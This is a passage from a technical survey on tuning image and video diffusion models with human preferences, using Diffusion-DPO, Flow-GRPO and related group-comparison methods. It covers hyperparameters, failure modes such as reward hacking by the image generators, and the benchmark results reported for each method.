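| Jiang and colleagues | SDXL | 2,048 | 2,000 | $5\times10^{-9}$ | 5,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,024 | Over 4,000 | $10^{-5}$ | 5 |
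| Yang and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B (video) | 512 | 500 or 1,000 | 1 to $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2 |

The batches are large because each pair gives a very noisy signal. Each update computes a pair's loss at only one random noise level, with one random draw of noise. Averaging over 2,048 pairs reduces the resulting variation. Using the same noise for both pictures in a pair also helps, and *Di3PO* (2026) describes this as standard practice.

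No single GPU can hold 2,048 pairs at once, so the program processes them in small groups and adds up the gradients before each update. Using 128 groups of 16 on one A100 GPU, Fu and colleagues needed 183 seconds and 57 GB of memory per update for Stable Diffusion 1.5. At that speed, 2,000 updates take about 102 GPU hours and go through the 851,293 untied pairs of Pick-a-Pic almost five times.

Learning rates are hard to compare between papers because some training programs multiply the quoted rate by the batch size and others use it directly. Jiang and colleagues put the effective rate of the original Diffusion-DPO at $2.048\times10^{-5}$, which is $10^{-8}$ times 2,048. A developer who copies "$10^{-8}$" without the scaling rule could be wrong by a factor of about 2,000. Much smaller errors also matter. When Kang and colleagues raised the rate from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$, the model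 collapsed. Its win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five automatic scorers, was 24%, compared with 69% at the lower rate.

The beta values of 5 and 5,000 in the table may describe the same restraint, since Yang and colleagues write the number of noise levels, 1,000, separately. When they varied beta on Stable Diffusion 1.5, very small values left the model far worse than before training. The best result came at around 1, and 10 was slightly worse. When Kang and colleagues lowered beta from 5,000 to 1,000, the average win rate hardly changed, going from 69.4% to about 69.5%. These tests suggest that a wide range of beta values is usable, but that performance drops steeply when beta is too low.

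A developer short of memory can train a LoRA correction instead of all the weights. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tuned the video model Wan-VACE this way at 240 × 416 pixels, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues) trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 10,000 samples in batches of two.

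### How the loss can fall while the pictures get worse

Very different updates can produce the same Diffusion-DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how much the denoising error changes on the winner relative to the loser. In the table below, the reference model's error is 0.1200 on the winner and 0.1300 on the loser, and the scale is 2,000, as in the worked example for Diffusion-DPO.

| Update | Winner's error | Loser's error | Winner's change minus loser's | Loss |
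|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner improves, loser worsens | 0.1198 | 0.1302 | −0.0004 | 0.371 |
| Both worsen | 0.1210 | 0.1314 | −0.0004 | 0.371 |
| Both improve | 0.1186 | 0.1290 | −0.0004 | 0.371 |

In the second row, the model has become worse at denoising the picture that people preferred, yet the loss is as low as in the first. Fu and colleagues found this pattern when they ran ordinary Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap between the errors on the preferred and rejected pictures widened as intended, but both errors rose, and long training produced oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

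Their analysis shows how raising the loser's error can harm the winner. Let $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the generator's parameters. A small update of size $\eta$, which lowers the winner's error and raises the loser's with weight $\lambda$, changes the winner's error by about

$$-\eta\left(\|\nabla_w\|^2-\lambda\,\nabla_w\!\cdot\!\nabla_l\right).$$

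The first term lowers the winner's error. The second raises it whenever the two gradients point in similar directions, and can outweigh the first. *Di3PO* favours pairs that look alike outside the region to be improved, because they concentrate the training signal. But similar pictures with the same noise are also likely to have similar gradients, so raising the loser's error can more easily raise the winner's too.

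Diffusion-SDPO, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, limits $\lambda$ so that the winner's error should not rise. Computing both parameter gradients for every pair is expensive, so the method uses the gradients with respect to the network's output, $g_w$ and $g_l$. For a squared error, these are simply the network's errors on each picture, up to a constant. The weight is

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l},$$

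limited to the range from 0 to 1, and set to 1 if the product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative. The margin of safety $\mu$ allows for the approximation. Suppose the errors are 0.1210 and 0.1314, as in the second row, and the two error vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The fraction is then about 1.2. With $\mu$ at 0.9, the value Fu and colleagues chose for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the loser's gradient counts for only 12% of its usual strength. With the 0.6 they chose for SDXL, it counts for 48%.

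They measured the effect on the HPSv2 test prompts, and the PickScores here are multiplied by 100:

| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 0.90 |
| Supervised, on winners only | 21.68 | 0.66 | 22.28 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the limit | 21.74 | 0.62 | 23.08 | 1.03 |

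The limit improves on ordinary Diffusion-DPO in all four columns, and each update takes 184 seconds instead of 183. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, plain fine-tuning on the winners does about as well. Jiang and colleagues note that the pictures in the preference datasets are generally better than this old model's own, so imitation alone helps. SDXL gets worse when it imitates the same winners, and its gain comes from the comparison with losers.

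Alibaba adopted a version of this safeguard for Ovis-Image and reported that without it, models frequently produced pictures full of noise or artefacts. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small updates, and the right $\mu$ depends on the model. Fu and colleagues suggest raising $\mu$ if the winner's error drifts upwards early in the run, and lowering it if the gap stops growing while the winner's error is stable.

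Liu, Kong and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss whenever the winner's error exceeds the reference model's. With a penalty weight of 1, the winner's rise of 0.0010 in the second row counts twice, so the difference becomes +0.0006 and the loss rises from 0.371 to 1.46. The losses in the other two rows don't change. Fu and colleagues tested an earlier penalty of this kind, DPOP, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reached a PickScore of 21.44, higher than ordinary Diffusion-DPO but lower than their own method.

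Researchers disagree about whether the third row, in which both errors fall, is a failure. Wu and colleagues observed the equivalent in D3PO, where the losers became steadily more probable under three different rewards. They consider this dangerous because a loser may contain violence or distorted bodies, so they add a penalty when its probability rises above the reference model's. On animal prompts, the penalty raised the aesthetic score from 7.28 to 7.80 but lowered HPSv2 slightly, from 28.57 to 28.42. In Fu and colleagues' successful runs, however, the losers' errors also fell. Whether this matters depends on the data, because the generator may still learn something useful from a loser that is only slightly duller than the winner, but an unsafe loser should not become more likely.

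### What to monitor and when to stop

The most informative curves plot the winner's and the loser's errors separately, each relative to the reference model's. A rising winner curve shows the main failure long before the loss does. These measurements are more reliable on held-out pairs, with the same noise levels and noise draws each time, because chance differences can otherwise hide a change of less than 1%.

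Another common training curve is implicit accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the winner, but it is a poor guide to picture quality. On 5,000 validation pairs, Kang and colleagues measured 48.3% for the released Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.7% for a version fine-tuned only on winners. Both figures are close to chance, yet both models beat the original model on all five automatic scorers.

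A run that improves the model at first can damage it if it continues for too long. Yang, Yang and colleagues trained CogVideoX-2B on 10,000 human-labelled pairs of videos. Its VBench score rose from 80.91 to 81.16 after 500 updates, then fell to 67.28 after 1,000. At 512 pairs per update, the longer run had gone through the dataset about 51 times, compared with about five times in a standard 2,000-update run on Pick-a-Pic. The number of passes through the data is therefore a better warning sign than the number of updates. Stable Diffusion 1.5 declined more slowly. After about 4,000 updates, its colours became less faithful and halos appeared around objects.

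A developer can save the model at regular intervals and keep the last version from before the decline, as in the DDPO experiments. The versions are easier to compare if they all use the same prompts and starting noise. The pictures can then be judged by people who do not know which version made them, or scored by reward models that were not used to label the pairs.

### Noise levels differ in usefulness

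Standard Diffusion-DPO draws all noise levels equally often, although the preference is easier to learn at some than at others. SIPO measures the reliability of each level with a ratio, $w(t)$, which divides the model's probability for a denoising step by the probability that the step would have if the clean picture were known. A ratio well below 1 means that the noisy example does not match what the model would do. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yang and colleagues found ratios below 0.9 only at the 64 lowest of 1,000 noise levels, where the picture is almost clean. Leaving out roughly these levels widened the gap between winners and losers, but the implicit rewards of both still fell. The winner's reward began to rise only when the team recalculated the ratios during training and dropped unreliable levels as they appeared.

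The team built two methods on this finding. The simpler one, clipping and masking, drops unreliable levels and multiplies the loss by $w(t)$, which is restricted to a narrow range around 1. SIPO instead places the inverse ratio inside the sigmoid, also restricted to a narrow range. This is meant to correct for pairs that come from a different model and to weaken updates to outputs to which the generator already assigns high probability. Without the restriction, the inverse ratio would cap the reward for raising an output's probability once that probability reached about 2.7 times the reference model's. Because the ratio must stay close to 1, the cap has little effect in practice.

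Most of SIPO's measured gain over ordinary Diffusion-DPO comes from clipping and masking. After 1,000 updates, CogVideoX-2B scored 67.28 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, 81.46 with clipping and masking, and 81.68 with SIPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the PickScores were 20.97, 21.57 and 21.68, in the same order. In a test with 200 prompts, people compared videos from four versions, including the original model, and ranked SIPO's first 67% of the time. Weighting cannot make up for unsuitable data. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on pictures from much stronger generators, ordinary Diffusion-DPO made the model worse, and weighting prevented the decline but did not clearly improve the model.

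Kang and colleagues studied the other end of the noise scale, where a picture is mostly noise and the generator determines its layout. The implicit rewards are smallest there, so the preference has little influence on the loss. Their method draws high noise levels more often and gives them more weight. Both teams call their problem levels "early timesteps", but Yang and colleagues count from the clean picture and Kang and colleagues from pure noise. Both methods therefore shift training away from nearly clean pictures. When Kang and colleagues only drew high noise levels more often, the average win rate fell from 69.4% to 67.8%. Doing so helped only in combination with their changes to the reference model.

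### When the reference holds the model back

A frozen reference prevents the generator from drifting but can also stop it from improving. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary Diffusion-DPO often changed Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures only slightly, so they copied the current model into the reference at regular intervals of 32 to 128 updates. Each copy makes the two models identical, which resets every margin to zero. A pair whose margin had reached 0.8, and whose sigmoid weight had fallen to 0.31, returns to a weight of 0.5.

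Replacing the reference too often, every 32 updates, left the generator unable to produce plausible pictures, because the reference deteriorated along with the model it was supposed to restrain. The team therefore monitored how far the reference had moved from the original pretrained model. They estimated this distance from the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a few winning pictures. Once it exceeded 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 0.003 for SDXL, they kept the reference fixed for the rest of the run. The generator could still change, but the reference restraining it would not deteriorate further.

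This change alone raised the average win rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 76.8%, and the adjustments for noise levels raised it to 78.8%. Fine-tuning on the winners alone reached 76.8% in the same test, so the advantage over it is again small for this model. On SDXL, the complete method reached 69.3%, compared with 65.1% for the released Diffusion-DPO model. All these figures come from automatic scorers.

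Li and colleagues' method moves the reference slowly, while the iterative baseline in *PrefPI* replaces it with the previous round's model. With either method, a developer likewise needs a separate check on the model's distance from the starting checkpoint.

### Classifier-free guidance

Many text-to-image samplers rely on classifier-free guidance to make pictures follow the prompt. During pretraining, the program sometimes leaves out the prompt, so the network also learns to denoise without one. At each sampling step, the network then makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and one without it, $\epsilon_u$. The sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

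$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_u+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u).$$

If the two predictions for one value are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a guidance scale $s$ of 7.5 gives 0.95.

The DPO loss compares predictions without this exaggeration, which makes the effect of training on the final picture harder to foresee. If training raises $\epsilon_c$ by 0.01 and leaves $\epsilon_u$ unchanged, the guided prediction rises by 0.075. If both rise by 0.01, the guided prediction rises by only 0.01. Both predictions come from the same weights, so changing one usually changes the other, and the loss controls $\epsilon_u$ only if training also includes some pairs without their prompts. A developer should therefore judge each saved model at the guidance scale users will have, and may need to choose that scale again after training.

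Jiang and colleagues turned guidance into a remedy for overfitting. Their method, preference-guided diffusion, trains a DPO model gently and then exaggerates what it has learned during sampling:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A weight $w$ of 0 gives the reference model and a weight of 1 gives the DPO model. Larger weights strengthen the preference without further training, so the DPO model can stay close to the reference, where it is less likely to overfit. A second version does not use the DPO loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the generator on winners and another on losers, then adds the difference between their predictions to the reference model's. Neither copy can lower its loss by getting worse at denoising, so this version avoids the failure where both errors rise.

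Six automatic scorers compared each model with the original SDXL on two sets of prompts. The released Diffusion-DPO model won 65.2% of comparisons on average, the first guided version 70.3% and the second 70.8%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first guided version did no better than Diffusion-DPO (63.7% against 63.8%), while the second reached 68.8%. For SDXL, scores improved up to a weight of about 6 and then fell, though they fell less for models trained for fewer steps.

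Running the reference model alongside the DPO model doubles the time needed to generate a picture. Jiang and colleagues showed that developers can avoid the extra time by training a single model to reproduce the two models' combined predictions.

### What "DPO is stable" means

DPO has a simpler training loop than reinforcement learning. An offline run has no value network to mispredict and no sampler to fill the next batch with the model's own bad pictures, so it seldom collapses suddenly unless a setting is badly wrong, as with the fivefold increase in the learning rate.

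An uneventful run may still damage the generator or achieve almost nothing. When Fu and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to Ovis-U1, an image model with 3.6 billion parameters, its HPSv2 score went from 29.86 to 29.97 and its GenEval score from 0.89 to 0.88. With the limit on the loser's gradient, HPSv2 reached 30.82 and GenEval stayed at 0.89. Developers therefore have to check the pictures throughout training, even though DPO is computationally stable.

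## Online reinforcement learning with group comparisons

In May 2025, two papers, *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO*, presented ways to run reinforcement learning on flow-matching image generators. Until then, according to *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because policy-gradient methods such as DDPO became unstable beyond small sets of prompts, often fewer than 100. Flow-matching models also lack the random draws that a policy gradient needs. Both papers address these problems by adding noise to the sampler and using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which had already improved reasoning in language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on this approach since mid-2025.

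### Scoring each image against its group

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to train language models on mathematical problems. For an image generator, one round works as follows:

1. The current generator produces a group of $G$ images for each prompt.
2. A reward function scores every image.
3. The training program turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group.
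4. An update makes the denoising steps behind above-average images more probable and those behind below-average images less probable. It uses the same probability ratio and clipping as PPO.
5. The updated generator produces the next groups.

The advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks for four bicycles and the reward is 1 minus the counting error divided by four. A group of four images might score like this:

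| Bicycles in the image | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Some programs divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation, which would shrink the advantages to ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor, the group size and the variety of the rewards as influences on the estimate.

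The group's average, 0.625 in the example, estimates the generator's expected reward. GRPO therefore needs no value network to predict it, unlike DPOK. This saves a lot of memory, since the value network is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). However, GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

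DDPO also used no value network, but its running average for each prompt is useful only if the prompt recurs. A group provides its own average the first time a prompt appears, which suits training on tens of thousands of prompts.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that tiny differences in a reward model's scores can count as much as a missing bicycle. For example, rewards of 0.64, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 would give exactly the same advantages as those in the table. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

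### Adding randomness to a flow sampler

Both teams add random draws through a stochastic equation like the one in Li and colleagues' derivation of the Flow-DPO loss, which leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. In Flow-GRPO, a step of size $h$ towards the clean image becomes

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z,$$

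where $z$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the image, as in the derivation of Flow-DPO. The sampler removes slightly more of this noise than usual, then adds new noise to make up for it.

With $a=0.7$, $t=0.5$ and $h=0.1$, an ordinary step would reduce the weight of the noise from 0.5 to 0.4. The correction removes another 0.049, leaving 0.351, and the new noise has a standard deviation of 0.221. If the model's estimate is accurate, the combined noise level is $\sqrt{0.351^2+0.221^2}=0.415$, which is close to the intended 0.4 and would be closer with smaller steps.

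Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so the program can compute the probability ratio and the KL penalty just as in DDPO and DPOK. Flow-GRPO learned slowly with the noise level $a$ at 0.1 and faster at 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much more noise spoiled the images so badly that they received no reward.

DanceGRPO uses the same idea for diffusion and flow-matching models. It gives all images in a group the same starting noise, so they differ only because of the later random draws. When several reward models score the images, it computes the advantages for each model separately and adds them up, which prevents a reward with a wide numerical range from dominating. It saves computation by training on a random 60% of the denoising steps in each update.

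Flow-GRPO saves computation by generating its training images in 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 used for finished images. The 10-step images look worse, but GRPO only needs the relative quality of images in a group, and even a rough image can show whether it contains four bicycles. The change made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Going down to five steps brought no consistent gain. In the released configuration, one round produces 1,152 images in groups of 24, which takes 11,520 denoising steps instead of the 46,080 needed at 40 steps per image.

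### Three models with three rewards

Flow-GRPO's main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model with 2.5 billion parameters. Training raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 of GPT-4o. A score for the spelling of text in images rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. However, these gains belong to three separately trained models, each with its own reward. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, tested the released versions on one another's tasks. They measured PickScore on a different set of prompts, so their starting value differs:

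| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| Trained on GenEval's rules | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
| Trained on text rendering | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |

The model trained on PickScore became worse than the original at placing and counting objects.

The GenEval model generalised within its own task. Flow-GRPO trained it with 60 kinds of object and tested it with 20 others, and the score still rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

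### Rewards that a program can check

Only the PickScore model learned from a reward based on human judgements. For GenEval, a program applies fixed rules to what the object detector finds. The counting rule is the one from the bicycle example. For colour and position prompts, an image earns partial credit for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. For text, a program reads the image and computes

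$$r=\max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}},\,0\right),$$

where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested. If a sign should read "BLUE DOOR" and the image shows "BLUE DOR", one of nine characters is missing and the reward is 0.89.

Researchers call such rewards verifiable. They suit online training because a program can score every new image immediately, while a panel of people could hardly judge 1,152 images in every round. Stored preference pairs may show mistakes that the generator no longer makes, but the rule stays useful as the generator improves.

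Fixed pairs have another weakness on difficult prompts. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 32 images with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of GenEval's 100 position prompts. For 31 prompts, none of the images was correct, so a dataset made from them would have no correct winner for those prompts. Online training may produce correct images later, after training on other prompts has improved the generator.

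A verifiable reward comes from rules rather than human feedback. Nobody compared the images, and the rules cover only what the prompt explicitly requests. The rise from 0.63 to 0.95 is therefore evidence for online reinforcement learning but not for RLHF, and it comes from the same test that supplied the reward. The PickScore model and Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, which uses learned reward models, are examples of RLHF.

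### Reward hacking and loss of variety

Without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO also reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the images' score from DeQA, a separate model that rates image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01, although training took longer. In the PickScore experiment, leaving out the penalty did not lower the quality scores, but the images converged on a single style and were nearly identical even when generated from different starting noise.

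Xue and colleagues leave out the penalty by default because they saw little difference in performance. Flow-GRPO's rewards were also nearly the same without it, but other measurements got worse. One of DanceGRPO's experiments shows a similar problem. When the team trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 alone, its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Models trained on this reward alone tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images. Adding a CLIP-based score for prompt match as a second reward raised GenEval to 0.687, but HPSv2.1 reached only 0.343.

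Checkable rewards can be hacked as well. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on text rendering. The letters grew until they dominated the picture, because the reading program recognises large, upright text more easily. In a study, 21 people saw images from the original model, two stages of Flow-GRPO training, and GDRO, the team's own method.

| Version | Automatic text score | Share of votes for best quality |
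|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 8.1% |

Participants judged the trained versions equal on spelling in 83% of comparisons. The last rise in the automatic score, from 0.87 to 0.95, therefore made the pictures less attractive without making the text noticeably more accurate. This contradicts the Flow-GRPO team's finding of very little reward hacking, but the two teams trained different generators.

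A KL penalty can also protect skills from earlier training. *V-GRPO* (Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy, 2026) trained a model on GenEval and then on text rendering. With clipping alone, the second stage reduced the model's GenEval score from 0.92 to 0.87. With the penalty, the GenEval score stayed at 0.91, but the text-rendering score reached 0.91 instead of 0.93.

Sampling still takes a lot of compute even with 10 steps, and GRPO gives every step of an image the same advantage. Branching methods address both problems by letting several images share their first denoising steps and then split. If two images from the same branching point receive different rewards, the steps after the split must have caused the difference. According to Liu, He and Li's survey, the branching method TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times as fast, and another, BranchGRPO, reduces training time by 55% compared with DanceGRPO. MixGRPO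 samples randomly only within a moving window of steps and deterministically in the rest.

Classifier-free guidance complicates training further. Zheng and colleagues consider it inefficient to optimise predictions both with and without the prompt, and they leave guidance out of their method.

### Methods between GRPO and DPO

Several newer methods keep GRPO's comparison within a group but train on finished images, as Diffusion-DPO does. They add noise to each image and use the ordinary denoising loss, so they don't need the probability of each sampling step. The sampler can therefore be deterministic, and the program doesn't have to store the intermediate steps that produced each image.

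**DiffusionNFT.** After generating a group of images, the program converts each score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. It then minimises

$$r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2,$$

$$v^+=(1-\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}}-\beta v_\theta.$$

Here $v$ is the true velocity for the noisy image, $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the model being trained, and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images. The beta in these formulas scales the update and is not the strength of a KL penalty.

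Suppose beta is 1, the old prediction for one value is 0.5, and the true velocity is 0.6. For a good image, with $r=1$, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 0.6. For a bad one, with $r=0$, it is lowest at 0.4, the same distance in the opposite direction. For an average image, the best prediction is still 0.5. Bad images therefore push the prediction away from the true velocity by a limited amount, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as the error on the loser grows.

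When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that used the bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. Training also became unstable when they replaced the model that generated the images with the newest version after every round, so they updated it gradually towards that version instead.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium initially scored 0.24 on GenEval without guidance. DiffusionNFT raised this to 0.98 within about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95 with guidance. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. A single model trained with DiffusionNFT on five rewards in stages scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path.

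**DGPO.** *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the DPO loss to whole groups. It computes GRPO's advantages and divides the images into a better and a worse set. With $D$ for the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-B\Big[\sum_{\text{better}}|A_i|\,D_i-\sum_{\text{worse}}|A_i|\,D_i\Big]\Big).$$

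The unknown term $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels, as it does in DPO, because the two sets' weights have the same total. In the bicycle example, each set's weights add up to 1.79. With only two images, both weights are 1 and the formula becomes the Diffusion-DPO loss. DGPO still generates new images throughout training, so it is an online method. It trained about 20 times as fast as Flow-GRPO overall and nearly 30 times as fast on GenEval, where it reached a score of 0.97.

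**GDRO.** Wang, Chen and colleagues generate and score all their images before training, so their method is fully offline. The loss makes the model's implicit rewards reproduce the ranking of a group and takes the size of the score differences into account. It does this by turning the scores into shares,

$$q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

and training the implicit rewards to produce similar shares. It then removes the best image and repeats the comparison for the rest. With $\tau$ at 0.05, the team's setting, the image with four bicycles would receive a share of 99.3%. For two images and a $\tau$ close to zero, the loss is the same as DPO's. It also has a familiar weakness, because the best image can become less probable while the gap to the others grows. The team therefore added the ordinary denoising loss on the best image.

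On FLUX.1-dev, GDRO reached a text score of 0.87 in 29.6 GPU hours, compared with 59.7 for Flow-GRPO. It reached 0.85 on GenEval in 68.4 hours, compared with 250.3. The training sets contained 16 images for each of 69,653 prompts, or about 1.1 million images. If the reported hours exclude the time spent generating them, the real saving is smaller. The results show that checkable rewards can also work offline, although Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of new images may limit GDRO on tasks that need more exploration.

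In **V-GRPO**, Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy keep GRPO's objective but treat the whole image as one action. They estimate its log-probability from the negative denoising loss, so the probability ratio becomes $\exp(L_{\mathrm{old}}-L_\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss on the generated image. Diffusion-DPO relies on a similar approximation. Earlier attempts to use it in online reinforcement learning gave poor results, which the team attributes to random variation in the loss. They reduce this variation mainly by using the same noise levels and noise for every image in a group and by spreading those levels evenly over the whole range. Together with a change in the loss weighting, this reduced the relative variation within a group from 17% to 3.8%.

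V-GRPO took 580 updates to match the average reward that DiffusionNFT reached after 1,700 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but its GenEval score was lower (0.91 against 0.94).

| Method | New images during training | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | Yes | 3 to 25 times Flow-GRPO |
| DGPO | Yes | About 20 times Flow-GRPO |
| GDRO | No | 2 to 3.7 times Flow-GRPO |
| V-GRPO | Yes | 2 times MixGRPO, 3 times DiffusionNFT |

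Multiplying these figures would be misleading. Zheng and colleagues measured elapsed time; Wang, Chen and colleagues counted GPU hours; and the V-GRPO comparisons are based mainly on the number of updates. The teams also used different generators and target scores.

### What Flow-GRPO teaches a generator

A generator can score higher because it has acquired a new ability or because it now does reliably what it previously did only occasionally. To distinguish between these possibilities, Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, before and after Flow-GRPO training. None of the prompts had appeared in training, and an image counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of objects.

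| Skill | Single image correct: before | After | At least one of 32 correct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% |
| Position | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% |

For the first four skills, the original model could already solve almost every prompt within 32 attempts. Training mainly made success on the first attempt more likely, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Matching the success rate of one image from the trained model took 4 to 10 images from the original. Developers could get much of this improvement without training by generating several images and keeping the one the detector scores highest. Choosing among eight images recovered 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position,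 but only 41% on position.

On position prompts, by contrast, the trained model solved the 31 prompts that the original had failed in all 32 attempts, and 93% of its images for them were correct. The original solved only 89% of the position prompts even with 128 attempts at each, while the trained model solved 94% with a single image. Zhang and Liu call this effect unlocking. Assigning the right colours to two objects showed a mixture of both effects, as did text rendering, where the share of exactly correct images rose from 19% to 64%.

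In their explanation, a comparison cannot reward placing the cup to the left of the umbrella if none of the images for that prompt does so. The network also cannot control the amount of random noise in the sampler, so it cannot search more widely when every image fails. But all prompts share the same weights. The original model often drew both objects but ignored the words for their position, and correcting this on some prompts helped with others. Some errors had no such common cause. The original model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector did not count as a bear, and the model trained with a KL penalty still drew a toy. The model trained without the penalty drew an animal, but gave all its images the same pale background.

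Variety fell even with the penalty. The average distance between images for the same prompt, measured by an image-recognition network, dropped from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of this drop is harmless, because wrong images differ in more ways than correct ones. The drop was largest for position, where the trained model tended to repeat one layout.

The study covers one generator and one algorithm, and it evaluates images with the same detector that supplied the training reward, not with human judges. Zhang and Liu also trained their own versions on position prompts alone to see which effect comes first. After 26,000 images, training had improved results only about as much as giving the original model one extra attempt. After 78,000, the success rate had risen from 17% to 53% for objects seen in training, and to 40% when both objects were new. An early rise in the reward is therefore poor evidence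 that the generator is learning a new skill.

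## Choosing a method by stability, cost and quality

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" when they introduced it in 2023. Stability, quality and cost are still the main reasons for choosing it over reinforcement learning, but the evidence for them is uneven, and many comparisons change several things at once. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, places DPO and GRPO in one family, where DPO is the offline method that compares pairs and GRPO is the online method that compares groups. The two methods usually take these forms, but they don't have to. When GRPO beats offline DPO, the advantage could come from the images newly generated during training, the use of groups or the loss.

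### The 2023 results on text

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 6 billion parameters. In their best-known test, they used DPO and PPO to train the same starting model to summarise forum posts. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

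In a direct comparison of the two methods, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness, but 47% when they did not. The wording of the instructions could therefore reverse a result this close.

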